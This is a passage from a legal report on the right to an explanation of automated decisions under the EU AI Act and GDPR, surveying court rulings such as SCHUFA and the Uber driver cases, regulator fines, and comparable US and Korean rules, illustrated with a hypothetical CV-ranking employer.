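Consumer associations may be able to sue on behalf of many people at once, because the EU's directive on representative actions covers the AI Act. This could help borrowers and insurance customers, but job applicants do not count as consumers under the directive.

### If the vendor withholds the information

The employer must give the explanation even if only the vendor knows how the ranker works, because Article 86 makes no exception for this. Article 13 is meant to prevent the problem by requiring providers to make systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output. Where applicable, the instructions for use must also describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output.

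*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes standard documentation that could help providers meet Article 13, and suggests that deployers could use it to answer requests under Article 86. The documentation would help explain how the method behaves in general, but the employer would still have to add what its own recruiter did.

If the vendor refuses to help, the employer has several options:

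- It can demand the information under Article 13 and its contract. For personal data, it can also rely on Article 28 of the GDPR, which already requires a vendor that processes data on its behalf to help it answer applicants' requests.
- It can complain to the market surveillance authority, which can obtain the vendor's documentation and order corrections. The authority must keep trade secrets confidential, so the employer may not see the documents.
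- It can test the system itself by changing one detail of a CV at a time and scoring it again.
- It can stop using the ranker, which does not explain past decisions but limits the number of people to whom it will owe an explanation it can't give.

Sometimes the vendor lacks the information because the model comes from another company. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs, except for some free and open-source components. The 2026 amendment added breaches of this duty to the list in Article 99(4), so the model's supplier can now be fined too. Employers with an older, exempt ranker must rely on their contract and the GDPR instead of Articles 13 and 25.

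Testing needs no cooperation beyond access to the ranker. It produces a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the result to change. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) applies the idea to generative systems and predicts that Article 86 will make explanations of individual decisions more important. But changing one detail at a time can miss details that matter only in combination, and a language model may score the same CV differently on a second run.

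### The dispute about the GDPR

Scholars have argued since 2017 about whether the GDPR already gave people a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that year that it did not, because the GDPR requires only an explanation of how a system works in general, not of why the system reached a particular decision.

Their paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), examines the possible legal bases for a right to have a decision explained. Article 22(3) lists safeguards for automated decisions, but an explanation is not among them. Recital 71 mentions one but is not binding. The European Parliament had proposed including an explanation in the article itself, but the legislators left it only in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation collects data, before there is a decision to explain. Article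 15(1)(h) can apply after a decision, but it uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14 and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests that it covers information about what the system is going to do. The paper calls the result a right to be informed.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later in 2017 that this reading gave too little weight to the word "meaningful". Information is meaningful if it helps the person exercise their rights under the GDPR, and an applicant can hardly contest a rejection without knowing what it was based on. They also rejected the distinction between explaining the system and explaining the decision, because someone who knows how a system turns inputs into outputs, and knows their own input, can work out why they got their result.

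That last argument works well for a simple points table. It works less well for the CV ranker, because an applicant's rank also depends on 211 other people's scores, and nobody can follow a large language model's calculations by hand. But the argument about purpose does not depend on this one. The Court of Justice came closer to Selbst and Powles's view in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, where it interpreted Article 15(1)(h) as a right to an explanation of how the organisation actually used the person's data.

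*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars doubted such a right would be effective, since the GDPR's rules cover only fully automated decisions. The overview finds the Council of Europe's modernised data-protection treaty, Convention 108, more generous. The treaty gives people a right to know the reasoning behind data processing when an organisation applies the results to them, even if a human took part.

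An explanation under Article 86 must address the particular decision, because "the main elements of the decision taken" can have no other meaning. The debate is now about what counts as an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that the usual technical methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that the word should be interpreted broadly in law. It calls for "justifiable AI" instead. These methods typically list the inputs that changed a score most. Such a list might tell a borrower that their postcode counted against them, but not why the bank thinks it is entitled to use postcodes. Article 86 does not clearly require a justification. Under Recital 171, however, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and for that the bank's reasons may matter more than how the model calculated the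 score.

### Explanation duties outside the EU

The oldest of these duties is in US credit law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards.

| Law | When the duty arises | What the organisation must disclose |
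|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | A lender refuses credit, with or without software | The specific principal reasons |
| California's privacy regulations, from January 2027 | A person asks about a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement | The system's logic, its output about the person and how the business used it |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | A high-risk system contributes to an adverse decision | The principal reasons, how and how far the system contributed, and the type and source of the data |
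| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A business offers high-impact AI | As far as technically feasible, the result, the main criteria and an outline of the training data |
| South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act | A person asks about a completely automated decision | An explanation of the decision |

The US rule avoids most of the difficulties of Article 86 because a lender must give reasons for every refusal, whether or not its software counts as AI and however much a human relied on it. But the applicant learns less about the process. The lender need not mention that it used a model, and the official commentary lets it give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the residence was too short. The rule covers only credit. Another federal law lets a rejected job applicant get a copy of a background report from an outside agency, but it is disputed whether an AI vendor's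 score counts as such a report.

Colorado's 2024 law, again useful mainly as an early model, required organisations to give reasons for a decision, as credit law does, and to explain the system's role in it, as Article 86 does. They had to provide both without being asked, and let people correct wrong data.

South Korea's AI Basic Act states as a general principle that affected persons should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. The specific duty, in Article 34, is to set up and carry out a plan for explanations. Like the oversight duty in the same article, it probably does not bind an employer that uses a ranker for its own hiring. An applicant to such an employer would have to rely on the data-protection law. That law has included a right to an explanation since March 2024, but the right does not apply if a human took a real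 part in the decision.

### Two answers to the rejected applicant

Suppose Article 86 applies to the ranker in May 2028, and the applicant ranked 187th asks for an explanation. A poor answer might look like this:

> Thank you for your interest in our company. We use AI-supported tools to make our selection fair and efficient. The system uses many factors, including skills, experience and suitability for the role. Our recruitment team made the final decision. Unfortunately, other applicants matched our requirements more closely.

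The employer could send this letter to all 207 rejected applicants without changing a word. It doesn't explain how the system affected the decision, and the sentence about the recruitment team suggests that someone considered the application, when nobody did. An adequate answer would be closer to this, with invented test results:

> You applied for a job as a payroll administrator. Our software compared the CVs of all 212 applicants with the job description and ranked them. Your score was 0.41 out of 1, which put you in 187th place. A recruiter read only the twenty highest-ranked CVs, so nobody read yours. The recruiter chose five people to interview and rejected everyone else. In our tests, two things lowered your score most. The software found no experience with payroll programs, which the job requires, and no employment between March 2024 and June 2025. When we added that experience to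 your CV and scored it again, you rose to 58th place. When we also removed the gap in employment, you rose to 17th, so the recruiter would have read your CV. We attach the text that the software extracted from your CV so that you can tell us if anything is missing or wrong. You can also send us comments, contest the decision or ask a recruiter to read your application.

The second letter covers both parts of Article 86, and the applicant can act on it. The attached text might show that the software misread the CV. If the gap in employment was parental leave, the applicant could start to build an indirect discrimination claim. The letter offers a human review because of Article 22 of the GDPR, since Article 86 requires only an explanation. Experiments are needed to test whether people understand such letters and make better use of their rights.

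The employer could write this letter only if it still had the log and could still run the same version of the ranker. Article 86 sets no time limit for requests, so one may arrive after the employer has lawfully deleted the score. The employer also has a legal reason to prefer the vague version, because "Nobody read your CV" comes close to admitting a solely automated decision, which Article 22 restricts. The applicant may be unable to tell that anything was left out.

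## How courts have judged human involvement and explanations

An employer that tells a rejected applicant that its recruitment team made the final decision may have to prove it to a judge. Credit agencies and ride-hailing companies have already made similar claims in court, with mixed results. Their cases concern the GDPR, because the deployer's duties in Article 26 of the AI Act do not yet apply.

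### When a score is already the decision

A woman identified in court papers as OQ applied for a loan. The lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

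The data-protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether calculating a score can itself be a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*, the CJEU ruled that it can, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

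The Court found that the score met all the conditions of Article 22. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software profiled people automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was insufficient, so the score also significantly affected people. Because the score played "a determining role" in the granting of credit, calculating it was itself a decision.

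The Court was also worried that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The credit agency would not have to explain the score to OQ, because it had made no decision. The bank might have to explain it but would be unable to, because it generally does not know how the agency calculates the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

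This means that a bank whose loan officer signs every refusal can no longer rely on the signature alone, because the decision may already have happened when the agency produced the score. The officer's conduct is still evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score. The Court set no percentage, but in an invented example, an officer who refuses 196 of 200 applicants with an insufficient score is probably letting the score determine the result. The score probably does not determine it if the officer looks at income, savings and collateral and refuses only 120 of them. A high rate of agreement is ambiguous, since a careful officer may agree with a reliable score most of the time, so a court would need to know what the officer considered.

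The judgment's reach beyond credit agencies is less certain. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, noted that the result depended on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about lenders. The argument about the gap also relied on there being three parties. An employer that runs a CV ranker makes the decision itself and is responsible for the tool in any case, so the gap is smaller. But the broad meaning of "decision" does not depend on the number of parties. If recruiters never look below twentieth place, the ranking seems to decide the outcome for everyone below it. A recruitment agency that sold scores to employers would be in almost the same position as SCHUFA.

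### Who has to prove that the score was decisive

The CJEU left national courts to determine how much a lender relied on a score. German courts disagree about who must prove this, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a review written two years after the judgment.

Several courts of first instance have made it easy for claimants. In April 2025, the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that SCHUFA's score determines lenders' decisions unless SCHUFA shows otherwise, because lenders pay for the score and SCHUFA is so central to the credit market. The claimant had evidence of specific refusals, and SCHUFA did not rebut the presumption. The court awarded EUR 3,000 for several violations. The Bamberg court reached a similar conclusion based on the score's commercial use and letters from banks, and awarded EUR 1,000. The Leipzig court considered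 an abstract risk of decisive influence to be enough. SCHUFA announced that it would appeal in all three cases.

The higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg have been stricter. They require concrete proof that the score determined the particular decision, and the claimants did not have it. They reject a general presumption partly because consumer-credit law also requires lenders to consider income, collateral and assets.

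The higher courts are right that the CJEU did not establish a presumption. But a rule that lenders must consider income does not prove that a lender did so, and a refused borrower can rarely find out how the bank decided. If the strict view prevails, many people will have a right under *SCHUFA* but be unable to prove it. The disagreement gives lenders a reason to keep better records. PayTechLaw advises lenders that want to stay outside Article 22 to document an overall assessment in which the score plays only a supporting role.

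The Wiesbaden court had not given its final judgment when the review appeared. German legislators were working on a new legal basis for credit scoring. If that basis satisfied EU law, the agencies could, with safeguards, lawfully calculate scores even where a score counts as a decision. Less would then depend on how each bank uses the scores.

### The Uber reviewers

Two levels of court in Amsterdam reached opposite conclusions about the same human review. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Three of them received messages that gave no details of the allegations.

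Uber's software looks for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. According to Uber, a specialised team then investigated each signal under internal protocols that required staff to consider other facts and circumstances too. The team could close an account only if two employees agreed. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's explanation, found "meaningful human intervention" and dismissed the drivers' claim, the Dutch law firm De Clercq reports.

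On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that result for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team in Kraków had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. Uber had therefore not shown that the review was much more than a symbolic act.

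The remaining driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account, and the court considered that enough to make real human involvement plausible.

An interview lets the person supply facts that the software never had, and it leaves evidence that a court can examine. It is not a perfect test of human involvement, since a company could hold a five-minute call and ignore everything it heard. Unlike Uber's protocols, which set out what reviewers were supposed to do, the interview was something a reviewer had done in that driver's case. An employer cannot interview 207 rejected applicants, so it would need other evidence that a recruiter had considered each of them.

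The Court of Appeal also treated proof differently from the higher German courts. Once the drivers had plausibly claimed that software dismissed them, Uber had to explain what its employees in Kraków contributed, and the drivers did not have to prove what happened there. Uber lost because its explanation was insufficient. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because Uber ran both the software and the review, while SCHUFA does not control what a bank does with a score.

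### What Uber and Ola had to disclose

The court gave three rulings that day, two on Uber and one on its competitor Ola. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the court treated several processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and closing accounts. The drivers had asked how these systems worked under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR.

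*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on all three rulings, explains that the companies had to name the factors that went into a decision and give their relative weight "at an aggregate level". The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber and Ola argued that this would reveal trade secrets. The court replied that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information.

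The court ruled against the drivers on the scope of this right to information, holding that it covers only decisions that are solely automated. It relied partly on the English and French versions of the GDPR. Metikoš finds that unconvincing because both versions can be read more broadly, and points out that Austria's data-protection authority granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. The narrow reading creates a practical problem because a driver must establish that no human took a real part in the decision before getting information that might have helped to establish it.

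In October 2023 the Amsterdam district court found that Uber had not complied with an order to give information to two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers, Uber had supplied only more detail about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, and nothing meaningful about the profiling. Uber maintained that it had to protect trade secrets and that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

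The EUR 584,000 went to the drivers and was separate from any regulator's fine. At EUR 4,000 a day, it covers 146 days of non-compliance. The judge refused to cap the payments and wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model.

The foundation Stichting WIE International has since brought a much larger case on behalf of drivers in seven countries. In an extract of the writ, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, it alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides by solely automated decisions. It cites a preliminary estimate by the economic consultancy Oxera that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch data set came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of EUR 7,508 a year. These are one side's claims, and the data come from drivers who made access requests, so those drivers may not be typical. If the case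 reaches expert evidence, a court may for the first time have to examine how such a system affects thousands of people.

### How much a company must explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused to give a customer, CK, a contract that cost EUR 10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her credit standing as insufficient. The information she later obtained from the agency suggested that her credit was good, so it did not help her understand the refusal.

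An Austrian court held that the agency had breached the GDPR, because it had neither given CK meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately explained why it could not. That decision was final, but nobody had specified what the agency had to hand over, so when CK tried to enforce it, the administrative court in Vienna asked the CJEU. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the Vienna court thought that the agency should, among other things, list the scores that other people had received under the same calculation rule in the six months before and after CK's. CK could then have checked whether the agency had treated her like everyone else.

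The CJEU ruled that the organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, according to IDPC's *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025), a notice from Malta's data-protection authority. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used.

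An organisation cannot meet this standard by sending the algorithm, because the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A complex calculation does not reduce what the organisation has to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, as the better of the two letters to the rejected applicant does.

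If the organisation believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot replace this weighing with a general rule that denies access to trade secrets, as an Austrian provision did. The agency can therefore no longer decide alone whether the weights in its formula must stay secret, though CK might still never see them.

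This judgment strengthens the right to an explanation, although Langenbucher and Bauer, in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*, question whether the ruling improves transparency. One reason for doubt is that the organisation chooses which changes to describe. For example, it could tell an applicant that "a higher income would have improved your score", which is true of almost any credit score, and leave out that their postcode counted against them. The words "actually applied" should rule out a generic answer. It is harder to tell whether a specific answer is also complete, and a court may need the formula to check.

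### Refusing a way to pay

An Austrian case now before the CJEU concerns how serious a decision must be before Article 22 applies. A consumer association is suing Universal Versand, a mail-order company that does not let some customers pay by invoice or in instalments. The Oberster Gerichtshof's *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2025), the Dutch version of the Austrian Supreme Court's reference, describes the company's decision process in detail.

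When a new customer asks to pay later, the company's system automatically queries a credit agency. If the agency does not know the person, the system refuses. If it does, the rating comes back as a colour:

| Rating | What happens |
|---|---|
| Green | The system accepts the order |
| Yellow | An employee consults the database and decides whether to accept, and on what terms |
| Red | The system refuses payment by invoice or in instalments |

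Customers the system refuses can still pay by credit card or PayPal. The company also has an internal rating that combines data such as address, age, product group and method of ordering. According to its privacy notice, for example, customers who pay for their email provider are statistically less likely to default than those who use a free one.

This is a common way to use human reviewers. They see the doubtful cases, where their judgment is most likely to add something. The employee who handles a yellow case probably takes a real part in the decision, but nobody looks at a red case unless the customer asks for a manual check afterwards.

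The lower courts sided with the company. The Supreme Court is also inclined to think that losing one payment method does not significantly affect a customer who has other reasonable ones, but after *SCHUFA* the court is not certain. The answer may depend on the customer. The average order is EUR 650, and someone without that sum in their account may need instalments to buy a washing machine at all.

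If Article 22 does apply, the company relies on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. The Supreme Court asks whether the automation itself must be necessary, and whether it matters that people could do the work with reasonable effort. The company receives 50,000 to 60,000 orders a month, and customers want to pay later for about 90% of them. The appeal court concluded that human checks were impossible in practice.

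That seems too strong. At two minutes each, checking 45,000 to 54,000 orders a month would take 1,500 to 1,800 hours, or the work of roughly ten full-time employees. The company's monthly orders are worth more than EUR 30 million, and checking only the refusals would take fewer people. Its better argument is that online customers expect an immediate answer, which even a large staff could not give at midnight. The CJEU does not appear to have ruled yet, and the Commission's proposed reform of Article 22 could settle the question of human checks in the company's favour before it does.

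### The first questions about Article 86

Questions about the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act reached the CJEU before the right applied to anyone. They came in three references, all from the district court in Sofia.

The first, *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), arose when the telecoms company Yettel sued a customer over unpaid phone bills. According to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, the customer argued that Yettel's automated calculation of fees fell under Article 86. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions. The Sofia court asked, among other things, whether the customer could learn which algorithm and parameters produced the invoices, whether a judge could demand the source code, and whether a human had to review the result. Many of the others concerned ordinary consumer law, such as the compensation due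 when a contract ends early.

Article 86 was a poor fit for this dispute because Annex III does not list calculating phone bills, and the software may not have been AI.

It is unclear how this reference ended. The same court made a second reference in the same dispute in July 2025, which suggests that the first had failed, yet *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) still described the first as before the CJEU in May 2026. The first reference does not seem to have produced a ruling on what Article 86 means. The CJEU declared the second manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025, without ruling on Article 86, because the Sofia court had not supplied enough information about why it needed an answer and how the EU rules related to national law (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

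The third reference, *DZI* (C-245/25), raises better questions. It comes from a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, in which the Sofia court wants to rely on an expert report produced with software that generates results automatically or contains elements of AI. The software was not meant for the EU market. The expert adapted it to European standards and checked its calculations against professional knowledge. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending.

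The Sofia court asks in several of its ten questions what the expert must have done. It asks whether a court may use the report only if the expert verified the output manually, and whether it is enough that the expert reviewed the result and changed the software's default settings to fit the facts. It also asks whether the expert must give a full account of the algorithm, including elementary calculations, and whether the expert's verification satisfies the right to an explanation.

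Verification alone should probably not be enough, because it gives the parties some reason to trust the number but does not tell them how the expert arrived at it. A party that wants to challenge a damage estimate needs to know the assumed repair costs, for example, and an expert could confirm the total without disclosing them. But a full account of the algorithm would go too far if the CJEU follows its reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

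The CJEU may never reach that issue, because the software may fall outside Annex III, which covers AI intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law. EU Law Radar says that this wording, read literally, does not cover an expert's calculation software, but suggests following *SCHUFA* and asking whether the court draws strongly on the output. The analogy is attractive but imperfect, because in *SCHUFA* the Court interpreted the word "decision", which the GDPR does not define, whereas Annex III depends on the purpose that the provider intended. A court-appointed expert may well act on the court's behalf, but nothing suggests that the maker of this software designed it for courts.

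The Sofia court also asks whether it may seek an interpretation of rules that do not apply yet, and whether the Act applies to legal relationships that began earlier. Smith doubted in May that either *Yettel Bulgaria* or *DZI* could succeed under Article 86 at that stage.

### Two American cases

A similar problem arose in the United States in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, where teachers challenged the use of scores that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district could end a teacher's contract because of a low score. A private company calculated the scores and kept its method secret, even from the district.

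The US Constitution requires public bodies to follow a fair procedure before they take away certain jobs. In May 2017 a federal court held that the teachers' claim under this rule could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The scores also depended on one another, so correcting one teacher's score could mean recalculating everyone's. The court rejected the teachers' other main claims, including that the system was irrational. The case settled that October, with the district agreeing not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

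The Houston court did not require the company to disclose its trade secrets. It considered the proper remedy to be stopping a public body from basing dismissals on a secret method, which may help a teacher more than an explanation would. Under the CJEU's approach, a judge can examine the trade secret in CK's case, but the agency may keep scoring people if it has a legal basis.

The constitutional rule generally does not bind private companies, so the claimants in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* rely mainly on their contract. They allege that the insurer cut off payment against doctors' advice by using nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It had stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make them. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota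 dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and of good faith continue, because they depend on whether the insurer kept that promise. The parties then began exchanging evidence, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the merits.

The complaint alleges that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Even if both figures are right, the reversals are weak evidence about the denials that nobody appealed, which could have been better or worse founded. The internal records may be more informative, particularly if they show how often staff departed from the tool's estimate. The case is also relevant to employers, because a company that promises applicants a human decision may have to keep that promise, whatever the law on AI requires.

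### What judges look for and what they have not yet seen

The courts have not adopted a common test, but they have found some kinds of evidence more persuasive than others. The last column applies these kinds of evidence to the employer with the CV ranker.

| What the court considered | Case | Evidence the employer could offer |
|---|---|---|
| How often the result follows the output | *SCHUFA* | The number of people ranked below twentieth place who still got an interview |
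| What the reviewer did in this case | Uber | A note of why the recruiter rejected this applicant |
| Whether the person could respond first | Uber | A request for missing information before the rejection |
| Whether anyone can check the result | Houston | The text extracted from the CV, and a second run of the ranker |
| How much the person stands to lose | Universal Versand | Little, since the applicant lost the chance of the job |

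The first two kinds of evidence can conflict, so a court would do well to ask for both. A recruiter may write a note on every applicant and still follow the ranking each time, or interview a few low-ranked people at random without reading anyone's CV properly. Written procedures alone seem to carry little weight, and they did not suffice for Uber on appeal. None of these rulings relies on figures for how long a reviewer spent on each case, although an employer could often get them from its logs.

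These rulings come from a handful of disputes, most of them about credit or ride-hailing. The claimants often had the support of a union or an association, which a rejected applicant usually lacks. The courts also saw few internal records. The Court of Appeal found that Uber had not proved a real review, but it did not establish what the staff in Kraków actually did. In *SCHUFA*, the Wiesbaden court stated that banks almost always follow the score, and the CJEU did not check this against loan files.

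No court has ruled on the substance of Article 26. Existing judgments can help to show whether a human took part in one person's rejection, but they do not settle how much training an overseer needs or when a deployer must suspend a system. Guidance from the CJEU could take years. OQ complained to the authority in Hesse in October 2018, and the CJEU gave its judgment in December 2023. If a dispute about a CV ranker began in December 2027 and took as long, the judgment would come in early 2033.

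## How regulators have investigated and fined users of automated decisions

In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. This is the largest fine any regulator has imposed over automated decisions. Judges mostly rely on what the two sides bring to court, but Article 58 of the GDPR lets data-protection authorities demand records, enter premises and carry out audits. Their decisions could therefore reveal more than court judgments about how organisations use automated decision systems, although most of the cases below began with a complaint.

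### The case against Uber

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human-rights association, complained to France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Swiss group PersonalData.io had helped the drivers seek data about the decisions affecting their work. The AP led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority helped carry out the checks, analyse the evidence and examine the draft decision.

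The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary posted on 8 October, describes how Uber's system blocked drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The system blocked an account temporarily if it flagged suspected fraud or if the driver's customer ratings were too low, and closed the account permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while they were blocked. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that Uber had breached the ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR and had not given drivers the information about these decisions that Article 13 requires.

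The CNIL reports that the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention". The AP therefore did not have to decide how thorough a review must be, so an employer whose recruiters look at some applications can learn little from the largest fine in this field. The finding is also compatible with the Amsterdam judgments, in which Uber had a team of reviewers, because those cases concerned permanent closures for fraud and the AP's finding on fraud covers only temporary blocks.

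Uber disputes part of the finding. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The AP maintains that software sometimes closed accounts permanently because of low ratings. The two authorities' announcements do not describe the records or interviews behind this conclusion, so readers cannot tell from them who is right.

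The maximum fine for these breaches is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The AP used Uber's turnover for 2025, about EUR 44.5 billion, which gives a maximum of about EUR 1.78 billion. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of turnover, or 46% of the maximum. Because the AP used recent turnover, Uber's growth since 2018 raised the maximum for conduct that ended in 2022.

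Uber considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine would come to about EUR 6.5 million for each of those drivers. But the count of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and it leaves out drivers whom the software blocked for suspected fraud.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. The fine may well be reduced or overturned. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the EUR 7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under legal challenge. That figure includes fines that courts may yet uphold, so it is not a failure rate. The AP says Uber has already stopped the practice. The fine does not compensate the drivers, but PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

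### Smaller fines in Italy and Germany

Other authorities have imposed much smaller fines on companies, mainly for leaving people unable to find out the reasons for an automated decision against them or have a human review it.

| Company | Fine | What it failed to do | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodinho, Italy, 2021 | EUR 2.6 million | Explain its rider scores, ensure that they were accurate and fair, and let riders reach a human and contest decisions | The authority ordered these safeguards and checks on the data and on customer ratings |
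| Foodinho, Italy, 2024 | EUR 5 million | Provide safeguards for automated decisions, among other breaches | The authority ordered new deactivation messages and banned the use of riders' biometric data |
| A bank in Berlin, 2023 | EUR 300,000 | Tell a customer why software had refused a credit card | The bank changed its procedures |
| A financial company in Hamburg, 2025 | About EUR 492,000 | Give customers adequate reasons for automated credit card refusals | The company improved its procedures |

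Foodinho delivers food for the Glovo group. Its software gave riders a score, and those with higher scores could choose their shifts first. A rider with a low score could therefore lose work even if nobody closed the account. The Italian authority opened its second investigation after a rider died in a road accident in Florence in 2022 and the company sent an automatic message saying that it had deactivated his account. It found that more than 35,000 riders were affected, and that safeguards it had required in 2021 were still missing.

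The first fine evidently did not solve the problem, perhaps partly because the company was still contesting it. A Milan court annulled the 2021 decision because it considered the fine excessive, and Italy's highest court set that judgment aside in 2023.

In the Berlin case, the customer had a good credit rating and a high income. When he asked why the bank had refused him, it gave him general information about its scoring method but would not say what had counted against him. The Hamburg customers also had good credit. Neither authority objected to automatic refusals in themselves, and the companies could have avoided these fines by giving specific reasons. The AP is now working on guidance about what such reasons should contain, and in April 2026 it opened a consultation on a draft, which also covers trade secrets.

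Being creditworthy probably made these customers more likely to complain. Someone with a high income who is refused a credit card suspects a mistake and complains, while someone with debts may accept an equally mistaken refusal. People also need to know that they can complain. AP research from April 2026 found that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware of their right to have a human intervene. The number of fines is therefore a poor measure of how common unlawful decisions are, and the cases that reach a regulator are unlikely to be typical.

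Authorities can also order changes without imposing a fine. In August 2026, according to PPC Land, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. The case is a warning for employers because the credit check came early in the process, as CV ranking does.

### Investigations that cover a whole organisation

Some investigations examine an organisation or industry more broadly. Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026) reports that the AP checked the Dutch tax authority on twelve points and found that it failed on ten. The problems included security, algorithms and discrimination.

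In November 2024 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published the results of its audits of companies that develop or supply recruitment software, with almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, which is too unreliable for a proper test of bias. An employer that bought one of these tools might never have noticed these problems, and a rejected applicant would have been even less likely to. The companies took part voluntarily, and firms with worse products may be less willing to be audited.

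### How regulators recognise a token review

The basic test that European data-protection authorities adopted in their 2017 guidelines is that a human must have real influence on the decision, not just make a token gesture. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this test back to older French and EU law. The guidelines also require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

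The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) has published the most detailed official guidance on applying this test. Its consultation draft of March 2025, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, groups its questions under four headings: the human, technology and design, process, and governance. The AP published the final version in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, it has the same four parts and includes requirements on workload, authority to override, training and monitoring. The guidance is meant to help organisations and does not bind courts. In the draft, the AP stressed that it was not a checklist, because the right answers depend on the decision.

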